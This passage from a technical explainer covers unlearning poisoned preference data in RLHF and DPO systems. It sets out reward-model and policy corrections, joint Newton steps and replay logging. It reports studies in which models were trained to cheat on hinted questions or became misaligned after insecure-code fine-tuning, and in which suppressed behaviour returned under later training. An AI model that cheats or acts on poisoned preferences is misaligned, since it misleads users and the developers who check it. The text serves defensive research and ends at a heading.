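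DPO avoids the mismatch because its loss has one term for each pair and depends directly on the policy's parameters. A developer can drop the terms for the removed pairs and continue training on the rest, keeping the original reference policy. In the two-response example, this leads to exactly the counterfactual probability of 81/82.

Reversing the removed terms is riskier. Suppose the developer minimizes the DPO loss on the 40 honest pairs minus w times the loss on the 50 poisoned ones. The reward gap g implied by the policy then settles where

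e^g = 30 / (10 − 50w).

When w is 0.1, this ratio is 6, and the policy's odds of picking A become 1,296 to 1 instead of 81 to 1. When w is 0.2 or more, there is no optimum, and training drives the probability of B towards zero.

*On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) identifies a more general obstacle for methods that use only gradients from the removed data. When a model was trained in several stages, the result of such a method depends on the order of the stages, so a method that ignores the order can't always match retraining. This applies to DPO models because developers normally fine-tune a model before running DPO.

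### How the old reward model brings the behaviour back

Suppose a developer repairs the policy perfectly, so that it picks A with probability 81/82. The old reward model still scores B 0.69 points above A. If the developer trains the policy on those scores again and keeps the original reference, the optimal policy still picks A with probability 1/17, regardless of where training starts. If each round uses the latest policy as its reference, the old behaviour takes longer to return.

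| Full rounds of training on the old reward model | Probability of A, original reference | Probability of A, latest policy as reference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| One | 5.9% | 83.5% |
| Two | 5.9% | 24.0% |
| Three | 5.9% | 1.9% |

A short training run might not reveal the problem, because the slope of the training objective is small when the policy strongly favours one response. A corrupted policy recovers slowly for the same reason. When the policy writes B only once in 82 responses, the slope is about an eighth of what it would be if A and B were equally likely. If the developer had pushed B down to one response in a million, the slope would be another 5,000 times smaller. Suppressing a behaviour too strongly can therefore delay its return, but it also moves the policy further from the counterfactual.

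The old reward model can also revive the behaviour without reinforcement learning. If it selects the best of 16 responses from the repaired policy, users see B about 18% of the time instead of 1.2%. If the developer then fine-tunes the policy to match the selected responses and repeats the selection, the share of B rises to 96%. Meta used its reward model to help choose fine-tuning examples in this way. A developer who uses the old scores to filter other training data would also favour examples that resemble B.

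Correcting only the policy also affects evaluation. The old reward model scores the repaired policy 0.64 points lower on average than the corrupted one, so a developer who picks the version with the highest reward would discard the repaired policy.

Developers may not need a full training run to check whether a reward model still favours a behaviour they have suppressed in the policy. Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* reports that OpenAI traced the goblin habit to a reward signal by having Codex compare reinforcement learning outputs that mentioned the creatures with outputs that did not. A developer could similarly use every reward model still in service to score matched responses with and without the suppressed behaviour.

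### How long suppression lasts

In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to misbehave and then compared ways of stopping them. In one experiment, the models learned to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following hints that pointed to a wrong answer. The researchers measured how often a model switched to the hinted answer on questions it answered correctly without the hint. For GPT-OSS-20B, training on the cheating data raised this rate from 26.1% to 70.3%.

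The paper compares supervised fine-tuning on correct answers with two forms of reinforcement learning. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The paper's own method, PEARL, adds a harder task to GRPO, in which the policy continues from a partial cheating response and is rewarded for recovering. The table shows the cheating rate for GPT-OSS-20B after each repair and after two kinds of further fine-tuning.

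| Repair | Right after the repair | After 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples | After 2,000 new cheating examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 11.1% | 35.5% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 12.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 21.8% |

Gradient ascent did much worse, leaving GPT-OSS-20B with a cheating rate of 44.7%. On the smaller Qwen3-4B it cut the rate to 0.6%, but the model then answered only 0.7% of the hinted questions correctly. GRPO alone failed on Qwen3-4B, leaving a cheating rate of 74.8%, because the model's own samples had too little contrast between good and bad answers. A short round of supervised fine-tuning beforehand lowered the rate to 1.3%. On Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning also held up better than PEARL against 2,000 new cheating examples.

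The original GPT-OSS-20B had never trained on the cheating data, so it is the counterfactual. Its cheating rate was 26.1%, far above the rates right after the three repairs in the table. The repairs made the model cheat less than it had at the start, which a developer might welcome, but they did not restore the original model.

In a second experiment, He and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on insecure code, after which 29.5% of its answers to unrelated, open-ended questions were misaligned. Training on general safety examples reduced this rate to 3.8% with supervised fine-tuning and 1.0% with PEARL. After training on 18,000 more examples of insecure code, the rate was 14.8% for the supervised fine-tuning model and still under 2% for the PEARL model. Fine-tuning on unrelated reasoning data made little difference in this experiment.

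Other research also finds that suppressed material can return. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning in language models, concludes that gradient ascent often hides knowledge that harmless fine-tuning can bring back. Yoon and colleagues cite work in which merely storing the weights at lower precision brought such knowledge back.

GRPO and PEARL need a trustworthy reward, because either method would strengthen the behaviour it was meant to stop if run on the contaminated reward model. He and colleagues used the correct answers as the reward in their first experiment and another language model's judgements in the second. Even a clean reward needs checking, since *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability* (2026) found that unlearning with GRPO can improve some behaviours while leading the model to new shortcuts. He and colleagues revived bad behaviour with fine-tuning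 examples but did not test whether an old reward model could also bring it back, so the figures above for that route are only calculations.

### Choosing which bad examples to suppress

Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Machine Unlearning for Cost-Efficient Preference Alignment*, found that suppressing bad responses doesn't always improve a model. They used gradients to estimate the effect of suppressing 150 random groups of 32 bad responses, and for some groups the predicted effect was harmful. Their method, Unlearning to Align (U2A), therefore gives each response a weight by solving a bilevel problem. The inner level lowers the probability of the weighted responses while penalizing changes to the model's parameters. The outer level chooses the weights that give the highest expected reward J. With the penalty's weight set to 1, suppressing a response with weight ω changes J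 by about

ΔJ ≈ −(ω/2) ∇J · ∇log π(y|x).

This is a form of gradient similarity, so it shares that method's main error.

On Llama-2-7B-Chat, gradient ascent on all the bad responses lowered one measure of attack success from 84% to 79%. Retraining without them lowered it to 60%, and gradient ascent with U2A's weights lowered it to 11%. The weights barely helped NPO, with attack success staying at 83%. The weighted gradient ascent also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity from 8.5 to 11.0.

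Feng and colleagues count beating the retrained model as a success, which makes sense because they want a safer model. But for a developer who wants to remove data, the difference between 11% and 60% is an error.

U2A also depends on the reward used in its outer level. In the two-response example, the old reward model would predict that suppressing B lowers the expected reward, so U2A would give B a weight of zero and leave the poisoned behaviour unchanged.

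### Two levels within one model

BLUR and BLADE are also bilevel methods, but neither involves a reward model. Their two levels are two goals for the same network, forgetting some data and retaining everything else. Let f(θ) be the loss for forgetting and r(θ) the loss on retained data. BLUR puts forgetting in the lower level:

minimize r(θ) among all θ that minimize f(θ).

Reisizadeh and colleagues found that the gradients for forgetting and retaining mostly conflicted during NPO training. BLUR therefore follows the forgetting gradient and adds only the part of the retaining gradient perpendicular to it. On a benchmark of news articles, BLUR improved forgetting by 19% and general usefulness by 11.7% over the leading alternatives.

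Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026) reverse the order in *BLADE*, using the inner level to repair retained abilities and then taking one small forgetting step in the outer level. They argue that forgetting in the inner level would do too much damage between corrections, because that level runs several times for each outer step. The forgetting step makes the model less certain about each token in the forgotten text and stops acting on a token once the model is uncertain enough about it, a limit that gradient ascent and NPO lack.

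BLADE's average scores were 6 to 9% above those of the strongest alternatives on three sets of tests. It also stayed stable through four successive removals, while the best competing method collapsed. That stability would be useful to a developer who receives deletion requests regularly.

But the scores do not measure how close a model is to a retrained one. On TOFU, a benchmark about fictional authors, the combined score is higher when a model is more useful in general and less likely to give the forgotten answers. With 1% of the authors removed, a small Llama model retrained without them scored 0.655, while BLADE scored at least 0.800. The retrained model still gave the forgotten answers an average probability of 0.166, presumably because some are easy to guess. Yoon and colleagues object to such scores because a method can do well by hiding answers that a retrained model would still give.

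Both methods could limit the side effects of correcting a policy. Neither would protect it from later training on the old reward model.

### What unlearning tests on poisoned data imply

*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di et al., 2024) tested eight unlearning methods on an image classifier and a GPT-2 model trained to judge film reviews. Poisoned examples made up 1.5 to 2.5% of the data. The conditions were generous, since the methods received every poisoned example and up to a tenth of the original training compute.

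No method removed the effects of every attack. One attack lowered the image classifier's accuracy to 81.7%. Ten more passes over the clean data raised it to 87.7%, close to the 89.2% reached by retraining, but the same approach usually failed against attacks aimed at particular images. Gradient ascent reduced the accuracy to 10%, the same as guessing. Most methods passed standard membership tests but failed a more sensitive test based on noise planted in the training data.

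Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons for the failures. Poisoned examples move a model further than random clean ones, so undoing their effect takes more updates. They also move it in directions that the clean data barely affect, so more training on clean data doesn't move it back. Experiments with simple linear models supported both explanations.

*MUBox* (2025) tested unlearning on flipped labels and backdoors in an image classifier and found that success varied greatly with the attack and the setting. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) considered developers who have found only some of the poisoned examples. Even retraining then fails, because the remaining examples teach the new model the same trigger.

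None of these experiments used preference pairs, a reward model or reinforcement learning. The results are most relevant to the reward model and to DPO, since both train directly on the poisoned examples. Methods that need a loss on the removed data are harder to apply to a policy trained by reinforcement learning, because it doesn't train directly on that data. The second explanation may apply to narrow attacks on preference data, because unpoisoned comparisons on other topics do little to correct scores on the attacked topic.

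However, Fu and colleagues used NPO to nearly eliminate planted words from DPO models, so suppression can work on a behaviour that is easy to recognize. The poisoning results are therefore a reason to compare a corrected policy with a retrained one, but they can't be used to predict how much influence a correction would leave behind.

### When correcting only the policy makes sense

The case for correcting only the policy is strongest when the reward model no longer trains policies, ranks responses, filters data or grades evaluations, and the developer keeps the removed pairs out of the next reward model's training data. Ordinary fine-tuning can still bring back the corrected behavior, as it did in He and colleagues' models, but the old reward model's scores can't.

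DPO does not train a separate reward model, so the developer can retrain the policy on the remaining pairs with the original reference model, provided the removed pairs were not also used to fine-tune that reference model.

Correcting the policy alone can also be enough when the developer only wants to change its behaviour. If a chatbot is giving dangerous answers, it is sensible to suppress them quickly, even if the resulting policy differs from one trained without the data. Suppression does not meet a request for erasure. The developer can correct the reward model afterwards, as long as nobody trains on its scores in the meantime.

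## Correcting both models together

If a developer corrects only the reward model or only the policy, the removed data still influences the other model. To correct both, the developer can either fix the reward model and then the policy, or calculate both changes at once from the equations that link them. The closest published method, Liu and colleagues' explainable RLHF, takes the first approach, but it is designed to improve answers rather than erase data.

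### From a bad answer to the pairs behind it

The method starts from bad answers because the developer doesn't yet know which preference pairs caused them. In the dialogue experiments, Liu and colleagues had the trained policy answer 500 held-out prompts and scored the answers with Beaver, an open reward model. They set a cut-off after people had rated 50 of the answers. For the smallest policy, OPT-1.3B trained with PPO, 29.4% of the answers scored below the cut-off.

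They then looked for preference pairs that could explain each bad answer. The last layer of a reward model usually computes the score as a weighted sum of internal features. Subtracting the other response's features from the preferred response's gives a feature difference for each training pair, and training tends to raise the score of that difference. The algorithm ranks pairs by how close their differences are to the bad answer's features, then adds them, nearest first, until some weighted average of their differences reproduces those features or comes as close as the whole dataset allows. For OPT-1.3B, it selected 1,073 pairs, or 2.4% of the reward model's training data.

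In one example, a user wanted to look professional at a coffee-shop interview, and the policy suggested leggings and a cropped sweater. The algorithm traced this to a comparison about comfortable trousers, where the labeller had preferred an answer recommending leggings. That label was reasonable, but the reward model had apparently generalised from it too broadly.

A match between features doesn't prove that a pair caused the answer. The method assumes that the policy produced the answer because the reward model scored it highly, but a policy also produces answers that were already common under the reference policy. The effect of deleting a pair also depends on how strongly the other pairs constrain the same scores, which the matching doesn't account for.

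After selecting the pairs, the method corrects the reward model by gradient ascent, lowering the probability it gives to the recorded labels. It then fine-tunes the existing policy, π_0, to maximize

E_bad[r_new(x, y)] − β̄ · E_other[KL(π ‖ π_0)].

The first average is over the prompts that produced bad answers, and the second is over the other held-out prompts, where the penalty keeps the policy close to its old behaviour.

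Liu and colleagues tested the method on dialogue from HH-RLHF and the TL;DR summarization dataset. The table shows how often the policy beat the supervised fine-tuned model it started from, before and after the correction. The reward-model judge was Beaver for dialogue and a DeBERTa model for summaries.

| Task and policy | Reward-model judge: PPO | After correction | GPT-4 judge: PPO | After correction |
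|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, OPT-1.3B | 68.3% | 76.4% | 68.0% | 78.5% |
| Dialogue, Pythia-2.8B | 69.8% | 75.8% | 67.5% | 76.5% |
| Summaries, Pythia-2.8B | 65.8% | 76.8% | 70.4% | 79.2% |
| Summaries, Llama-2-7B | 63.6% | 75.2% | 68.4% | 72.5% |

The correction also raised the win rates of policies trained with ReMax, another reinforcement learning algorithm, by 6.6 to 13.3 points.

### What the win rates leave open

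Liu and colleagues considered deleting the selected pairs and retraining, but object that this takes a lot of compute and would remove the pairs' influence from the whole policy, including on prompts where they help. The comparison about trousers, for instance, is still useful for questions about casual clothes. The method therefore deliberately keeps some of the pairs' influence, using the KL penalty to keep the policy close to one trained on all the pairs. If a user has withdrawn consent, however, that remaining influence should also be removed.

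The paper never compares the corrected models with a retrained pair. Its appendix supports the efficiency claim by counting examples, and puts the policy fine-tuning data at about 3% of the original reinforcement learning data. The policy's win rate can rise even if the policy has moved further from the counterfactual.

The experiments also lack a control that fine-tunes the policy in the same way on the uncorrected reward model, so some of the gain could come from the extra training. For OPT-1.3B and PPO, Beaver rated the corrected policy's answer above the old one's on 76.5% of the bad prompts and 73.4% of all 500. This implies a win rate of about 72% on the other prompts, where the objective was only meant to keep the policy close to its old behaviour. Win rates don't measure margins, so many of these wins may be slight. But unlearning a few misleading pairs seems unlikely to explain such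 a broad improvement.

The penalty matters. Without it, the win rate rose to 88.2% on the bad prompts but fell to 43.7% overall, which implies a win rate of only about 25% on the other prompts. The paper gives no error bars. The researchers also used Beaver both to select the bad answers and to judge the results, although evaluation with GPT-4 showed similar gains.

Neither step of the method stops at the right point for removal, either. Gradient ascent on the selected pairs has no optimum, so in the two-response example it would raise the reward gap from −0.69 past the correct value of 1.10. Running it for twice as long as needed would take the gap to 4.24.

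*Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves that, in some two-layer ReLU networks, a single gradient ascent step of the right size can bring the model close to a solution for the remaining data. The step size has to match the weight that the removed example had in the original solution, and a developer would have to work this out for each example.

The policy step's objective has no KL penalty on the bad prompts. If honest labellers prefer A to B by 21 to 19 on one of these prompts, and β is 0.25, the counterfactual policy picks A 60% of the time. Without the penalty, the best policy for that prompt always picks A.

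### A joint correction, step by step

A joint correction would estimate how both models should change when preference pairs are removed, including the policy's effect on later comparisons. The procedure below is constructed from the theory of the coupled loop, and no published study appears to have run it on a language model's reward model and policy.

1. **Choose the counterfactual.** The equations in step 3 estimate the rerun counterfactual. For the fixed-log version, set L_φθ to zero, which turns the procedure into a correction of the reward model followed by one of the policy.
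2. **Compute the removed pairs' gradient.** Add up the gradients of the reward model's loss on the pairs in S to get ∇ℓ_S.
3. **Solve for both changes.** Find Δφ and Δθ such that

   L_φφ Δφ + L_φθ Δθ = ∇ℓ_S

   J_θφ Δφ + J_θθ Δθ = 0.

4. **Update both models.** Add Δφ to the reward model's parameters and Δθ to the policy's. If S is large, reduce its weight in stages and solve again at each stage.
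5. **Resume training briefly.** Delete S, collect comparisons of the corrected policy's responses and run the ordinary loop for a short time.
6. **Test both models.** On a small version of the system, compare them with a retrained pair. On the full system, check whether another round of training brings the old behaviour back.

Step 3 uses the equations of the coupled loop, with S fully deleted. Ordinary conjugate gradient can't solve them together because their combined matrix isn't symmetric. A developer could use a solver for non-symmetric systems, or alternate between the equations, solving the first for Δφ and the second for Δθ until both stop changing. Each pass of the alternating method simulates one round of the training loop without collecting new labels. The method diverges if the feedback strength exceeds 1.

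A result by Gauthier and colleagues makes it easier to obtain the term L_φθ, which describes how comparisons would change under a different policy. They prove that the reward model's sensitivity to the policy equals an average, over the policy's own responses, of each response's influence on the reward model times the gradient of that response's log-probability. A developer can estimate this average from already labelled comparisons, provided the current policy wrote the responses. The estimate will be poor for responses the policy rarely writes.

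Real training seldom reaches the optimum that the equations assume. *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling* (2026) notes that people usually apply implicit differentiation at an approximate solution, because the exact one is rarely available. The correction can then either include the gradient left over from unfinished training or omit it. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025) writes a Newton correction as a search for the point where the remaining data's gradient is zero. Applied to both models, this correction would include the leftover gradient, so it would remove S and also finish the training. Putting only ∇ℓ_S on the right-hand side, as in step 3, omits the leftover gradient, which suits a counterfactual in which training without S stopped equally early.

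A developer also can't use the published update for minimax models as printed, because it would leave the policy unchanged. The derivation by Liu, Lou and colleagues drops the shift that the deletion causes directly in the partner model, then updates each set of parameters using the removed examples' gradient for that set. Preference pairs have no gradient for the policy, which changes only because the reward model does.

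*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) covers part of the procedure, since it changes only the policy. It trains a language model with PPO, and the reward is a score that measures how strongly an output depends on the data to be forgotten.

### Five corrections in the two-equation model

In the two-equation model, the reward model's error is φ = 1 + 0.5θ and the policy's is θ = φ, so both settle at 2. Deleting the removed set takes the 1 out of the first equation. The table shows the errors after the first correction and after many more rounds of the loop. In the first row, the policy is not retrained.

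| Correction | Reward model and policy after the first correction | Where they settle |
|---|---|---|
| Refit the reward model only | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 |
| Repair the policy only | 2 and 0 | 2 and 2 |
| Alternate refits, using fresh comparisons | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Solve for both models | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Solve for both, then train on the old comparisons | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |

Refitting only the reward model leaves it with an error of 1, because half the policy's error returns to the reward model through the comparisons. Repairing only the policy works until training resumes. If the developer then refits the reward model on the repaired policy's comparisons and the remaining pairs, both errors drift back to 2.

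Solving Δφ − 0.5Δθ = −1 and Δθ = Δφ together gives Δφ = Δθ = −2. This removes the error in one step, whereas alternating refits halve it each round.

The last row shows why step 5 calls for new comparisons. A policy with an error of 2 generated the old comparisons, so they add 1 to the reward model's error no matter how good the current policy is. If the developer keeps training on them, both models return to an error of 1. That is the correct result for the fixed-log counterfactual, but for the rerun counterfactual it means that half of the removed set's original effect has come back.

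Mixing old and new comparisons gives a result between those from using either alone. If a share k of the comparisons are old, the errors settle at 2k/(1 + k). That is 0.67 when half are old and 0.18 when a tenth are.

In the model, the developer could compromise by using the joint equations to calculate the reward model's change, −2, and then training the policy on the corrected scores in the ordinary way. This also reaches 0 for both and avoids estimating the change in the policy's weights. But if the developer refits the reward model on the old policy's comparisons before retraining the policy, the reward model's error goes back to 1.

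### When a joint step overshoots

The joint solution is exact in the two-equation model because the equations are linear. *Minimax Gaussian Mechanisms for Continual Machine Unlearning* (2026) proves the corresponding result for a single model, that one Newton step is exact if the curvature is constant. If the curvature varies and the starting point is close enough, each further step roughly squares the error. When 5% of the data is removed, the error is on the order of 0.05² after one step and 0.05⁴ after two, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

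The two-response loop starts too far from the result it would reach without the poisoned labels. With them, the policy settled on picking A about 40% of the time, compared with 98.8% without them. The table compares ways to reach 98.8%.

| Correction | Reward gap | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| Joint step, using the curvature of all labels | 1.42 | 99.7% |
| Joint step, using the curvature of the remaining labels | 7.27 | almost 100% |
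| Remaining labels' curvature, poison removed in five stages | 0.65 | 93.2% |
| The same, with three more solves | 1.05 | 98.5% |
| Refit on fresh honest comparisons, then retrain the policy | 1.10 | 98.8% |
| Counterfactual pair | 1.10 | 98.8% |

Leaving the removed labels out of the curvature made the estimate much better in the one-pass example, but here it makes the joint step far too large. The step is the removed labels' gradient divided by the difference between the curvature and the estimated feedback. Leaving the labels out lowers the curvature from 34.1 to 21.6, but the feedback term stays at 18.4, so the difference falls from 15.7 to 3.2.

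The estimated feedback is also misleading, because it depends on the poisoned labels. Honest labellers prefer A by three to one whatever the policy writes, so the feedback disappears once the poisoned labels are removed. A joint step taken at the old policy can't account for this.

Another full solve slightly worsens the gap, from 7.27 to 7.52. At that point the policy writes almost no B, so there are almost no useful comparisons and both models' gradients are close to zero. A developer who watched only the gradients would think the correction had worked, so it is safer to check the reward gap on a fixed set of comparisons.

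Sequential correction is better in this example. The poisoned policy still produces enough pairs containing both responses for a single fresh refit to give exactly the right reward gap between them. The joint step is more useful when the old policy caused some kinds of response to be missing from later comparisons, as in the earlier case where labellers saw only flattering answers. Even then, its estimates come from those same incomplete comparisons.

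Large networks add to these problems. *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) notes that the inverse Hessian can be arbitrarily large when the loss is not convex, and adds damping to limit it. *On Newton's Method to Unlearn Neural Networks* (2024) proposes CureNewton, which uses cubic regularization, a penalty on long steps. The penalty could help with overshooting, but the paper's analysis covers one model and leaves formal removal guarantees to future work.

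Taking more Newton steps can also help. According to *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025), one step isn't enough when the number of parameters grows in proportion to the number of examples, even for a single deletion. After two steps, a developer needs to add much less random noise to hide what remains of the removed data. This result also applies to a single model, and nobody has proved an equivalent for a reward model and policy with different objectives.

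### Accuracy, cost and a wrong Hessian

Alternating refits need no Hessian, but they can take many rounds. The table uses the two-equation model with different feedback strengths. The second column gives the number of refits needed to remove 99% of the error. The last two columns show how a mistake in the estimates affects a single joint step.

| Feedback strength m | Refits needed | Error left if the reward model's curvature is 10% too high | Overshoot if m is 0.05 too high |
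|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 7 | 17% | 11% |
| 0.9 | 44 | 50% | 100% |

A joint step would save the most work when m is 0.9, but it is also least reliable there. Overstating the curvature, as damping does, is safer than understating it. If the curvature is overstated by a factor of two, half the error remains after the first step, and each repeat with the same curvature halves it again. If the developer instead estimates m as 0.95, the first step leaves an equally large error in the opposite direction, and each repeat reverses the sign again. A higher estimate makes the error grow with every solve.

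A wrong Hessian does less harm in a sequential correction. If the developer refits the reward model by ordinary training, they don't need a Hessian. If they use an influence estimate instead, an error in the curvature affects the reward model's scores, but feedback doesn't amplify it further. *Towards Source-Free Machine Unlearning* (2025), which estimates the Hessian without access to the remaining data, found that unlearning got worse as the number of forgotten examples rose. The same weakness would affect both approaches whenever S is large.

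Each round of alternating refits requires new human-labelled comparisons, followed by another run of policy training. Most developers could not manage forty-four rounds. The joint step replaces most of that labelling with heavy computation. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Machine Unlearning via Influence Approximation*, argue that Hessian calculations make influence-based unlearning impractical for large models and frequent requests, even with only one model to correct.

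Updating only low-rank adapters would make the system smaller and may also limit damage to the policy. When Toufikuzzaman and colleagues replaced adapters with full fine-tuning in BLADE, a score for retained knowledge fell from 0.658 to 0.306. But if the original training changed all the weights, correcting only the adapters may be unable to reach the counterfactual.

Frequent deletion requests add another difficulty because each approximate correction starts from the result of the last one. *Correlation-Guided Fast Machine Unlearning via Hessian Analysis* (2026) notes that errors build up over successive Hessian-based deletions. *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* (2026) shows that, in some settings, two or three Newton steps per deletion (depending on the guarantee) are enough to contain these errors with high probability if the developer adds the right amount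 of noise. In a joint loop, errors in one model would also pass to the other between requests. Alternating refits can correct such errors if the feedback strength is below 1.

### When to use each approach

| Situation | Better choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| People labelled every comparison before policy training | Sequential | The policy has no effect on the comparisons, so a joint solution adds nothing |
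| Feedback is weak and new labels are affordable | Sequential, with alternating refits | The error shrinks quickly and no Hessian is needed |
| Feedback is strong but below 1, S is small and training has nearly converged | Joint, followed by short training | It could replace many rounds of labelling |
| S is a large, coordinated group | Sequential, or joint in small stages | A full joint step can overshoot badly |
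| Training stopped early, or prompts and reference policies keep changing | Sequential | The loop has no settled point for the equations to describe |
| The target is the fixed-log counterfactual | Sequential | The later comparisons stay as they are |
| The aim is better answers, and some influence may remain | The method of Liu and colleagues | It improved win rates without full retraining |

The conditions for a joint correction may be rare in practice. For example, Meta's chat models may have had strong feedback, but their training loop never settled.

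## Retraining or replaying both models

Retraining starts from weights that predate the removed set S and runs the original procedure on the remaining data, whereas most of the corrections described so far edit models already influenced by S. In iterated training, this means repeating every round, using the stored comparisons for the fixed-log counterfactual or newly labelled ones for the rerun counterfactual.

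### Restarting from a saved checkpoint

If the developer saved both models before S affected either of them, retraining can start from those copies. In a loop with 15 versions, like Meta's, removing a bad batch that entered at the twelfth version would require repeating four rounds.

Checkpoints save much less work in one-pass training. Deleting a pair changes the reward model's scores, which affect the policy from its first update, so the developer has to repeat policy training in full. Only the reward model's training can resume from a checkpoint, and developers usually shuffle the pairs, which scatters S across that run. Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, calculates that if m removed examples sit at random positions in a single pass, the expected share of training to repeat is about m/(m + 1), even with a checkpoint just before the earliest one. On average, the developer would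 repeat half the run to remove one comparison and about 95% of it to remove a user's 20 comparisons.

Abdullah X also tested whether replay can be exact. The replay repeats the logged updates in order but replaces each removed example with a zero-weight dummy text, so batch sizes, seeds and learning rates stay the same. After removing a random 5% of the examples from a training run of the language model Pythia 2.8B, the replay matched a separately executed reference run bit for bit in all 2.8 billion parameters. The replay took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original run, so it saved almost no time. The tests used a single GPU and involved neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning.

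The same method could work for a reward model if its loss sums the losses of the individual pairs. If it averages them, deleting a pair changes the divisor and rescales all the others in its batch. The developer also has to decide whether to leave gaps where examples were deleted or pack the remaining examples into new batches. In Abdullah X's tests on a smaller model, these two choices always gave different weights. Both are reasonable ways to train without S, so a developer who claims bit-for-bit removal has to specify which one they mean.

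### What the log has to contain

Replaying a reward model and policy requires records that developers may not keep by default.

| What to store | Why |
|---|---|
| Each preference pair, with its labeller, batch and date | To find S and refit the reward model without it |
| Which version of the policy wrote each response | To tell which comparisons S could have influenced |
| The order of the data, learning rates and random seeds, for both models | To repeat the updates in the same way |
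| Checkpoints of both models, their optimizers and the reference policy | To restart from before S |
| The responses sampled during policy training, with their scores | To check that the log reproduces the deployed policy |
| Software versions and hardware settings | To avoid differences that have nothing to do with S |

Seeds alone will not reproduce the sampled responses. In *Different Parallelism, Same Bits*, Zhu, Xin and colleagues (2026) compared the probabilities that different runs of a language model gave to the same tokens. Two runs of the same software with the same settings differed 95 to 97% as much as the sampling software differed from the training software. GPUs can add numbers in a different order each time, and rounding makes the total depend on the order. Changing one number in the model's input by a single rounding unit produced 69 to 91% of that difference on later tokens.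 Once a difference changes a sampled token, the rest of the response can change too, so the log has to include the text of the responses.

Better software can remove some of this randomness. Zhu and colleagues' system, UniMatch, makes token probabilities identical in sampling and training at close to normal speed, although some gradients still depend on how the training software divides its work among GPUs. For pretraining, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, fixed the order of the data and of every sum. This made each step of a cluster's training run repeatable bit for bit on other hardware, but core operations ran several times slower. Results can also depend on the software version. *Rollout Cards* (2026) cites a case in which reward curves diverged between two versions of the sampling software on the same seed.

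Even with a perfect log, a developer can only replay the policy's original training. After preference data is deleted, the retrained reward model gives different scores, so the first update produces a different policy, which then generates different responses. The developer can replay the reward model's updates from the remaining stored pairs but has to sample the policy's responses again. The new policy is therefore a random draw from the policies that training without the deleted data could have produced.

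Recording which policy wrote each response also allows a compromise between the two counterfactuals. A developer who can't repeat months of labelling could replace only the comparisons whose responses came from policies trained on S, or perhaps only those on topics S covered.

The log is itself a privacy risk. Pathak and Krishna point out that it contains the removed user's data, as does every checkpoint saved after that user first took part. The developer therefore has to delete these after the replay, and should save new checkpoints during the replay for later requests.

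### Ordered replay in robots that several people correct

Pathak and Krishna's robot study compares replay with rerunning the whole deployment without one user, which was possible because the users were scripted programs. The evidence comes from a related setting, since the robots had no reward model and learned by imitating users' corrections. One simulated robot carried an object through either of two gaps in a wall, and the other was a three-jointed arm that placed an object on a shelf. Three users with different preferences took turns, each correcting the robot in four sessions of ten attempts. After each session the policy trained for 200 steps. Half of each batch came from the new corrections, a quarter from earlier sessions' corrections (the replay buffer) and a quarter from the original demonstrations.

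The experiment compared two ways of removing a user's corrections. One-pass retraining mixed all the remaining corrections together and trained the base policy on them once. Ordered replay started from the checkpoint before the user's first session and repeated the remaining sessions in order. Because it used the corrections as recorded, it produced the fixed-log counterfactual, and the experiment tested how close this was to the rerun counterfactual.

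The users corrected the robots in two ways. A takeover user seized control and finished the attempt. A partial user only nudged the robot, so that the recorded action was

a = (1 − α) · robot's action + α · user's preferred action.

The table shows the results for takeovers and for nudges with α at 0.3. The last two columns give the share of the user's influence that remains beyond what noise explains. Slightly negative values mean that no remaining influence was detectable.

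| Robot and correction | Replay's distance from the counterfactual, in noise floors | Influence left by replay | Influence left by one-pass retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery, takeover | 0.91 | −9% | 15% |
| Arm, takeover | 0.90 | −4% | 3% |
| Delivery, partial | 1.50 | 23% | 25% |
| Arm, partial | 1.69 | 26% | 25% |

With takeovers, replay came as close to the counterfactual as training noise allowed. One-pass retraining of the delivery robot ended 1.30 noise floors away from the counterfactual. To find out why, Pathak and Krishna had every user correct the base robot, which had learned only from the original demonstrations, so that no user's corrections could depend on another's. One-pass retraining still ended 1.30 noise floors away, which rules out dependence between users as the main cause. Replaying the sessions in shuffled order moved the result 0.44 noise floors further from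 the counterfactual. One-pass retraining fails because it doesn't preserve the order of training, in which the latest sessions come last. On the arm, removing the dependence between users cut one-pass retraining's error by only 26%.

Training order also affects unlearning in language models. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* reports fine-tuning models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on the same four datasets in different orders, then applying the same unlearning procedure. The resulting loss of accuracy on a mathematics test varied by over 20% between orders. The experiment tested methods that use only the removed data, so it does not show how much one-pass retraining would lose.

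In RLHF, whether the developer has to replay the rounds in order depends on where each round starts. If every round refits the reward model from the same initial weights on the whole log and trains the policy from the same fine-tuned model, the final reward model and policy depend on earlier rounds only through the log. Repeating the last round without S then gives the fixed-log counterfactual. If each round continues from the previous policy, or the reference policy is an average of earlier checkpoints, the developer has to replay the rounds in order.

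### Why replay failed with partial corrections

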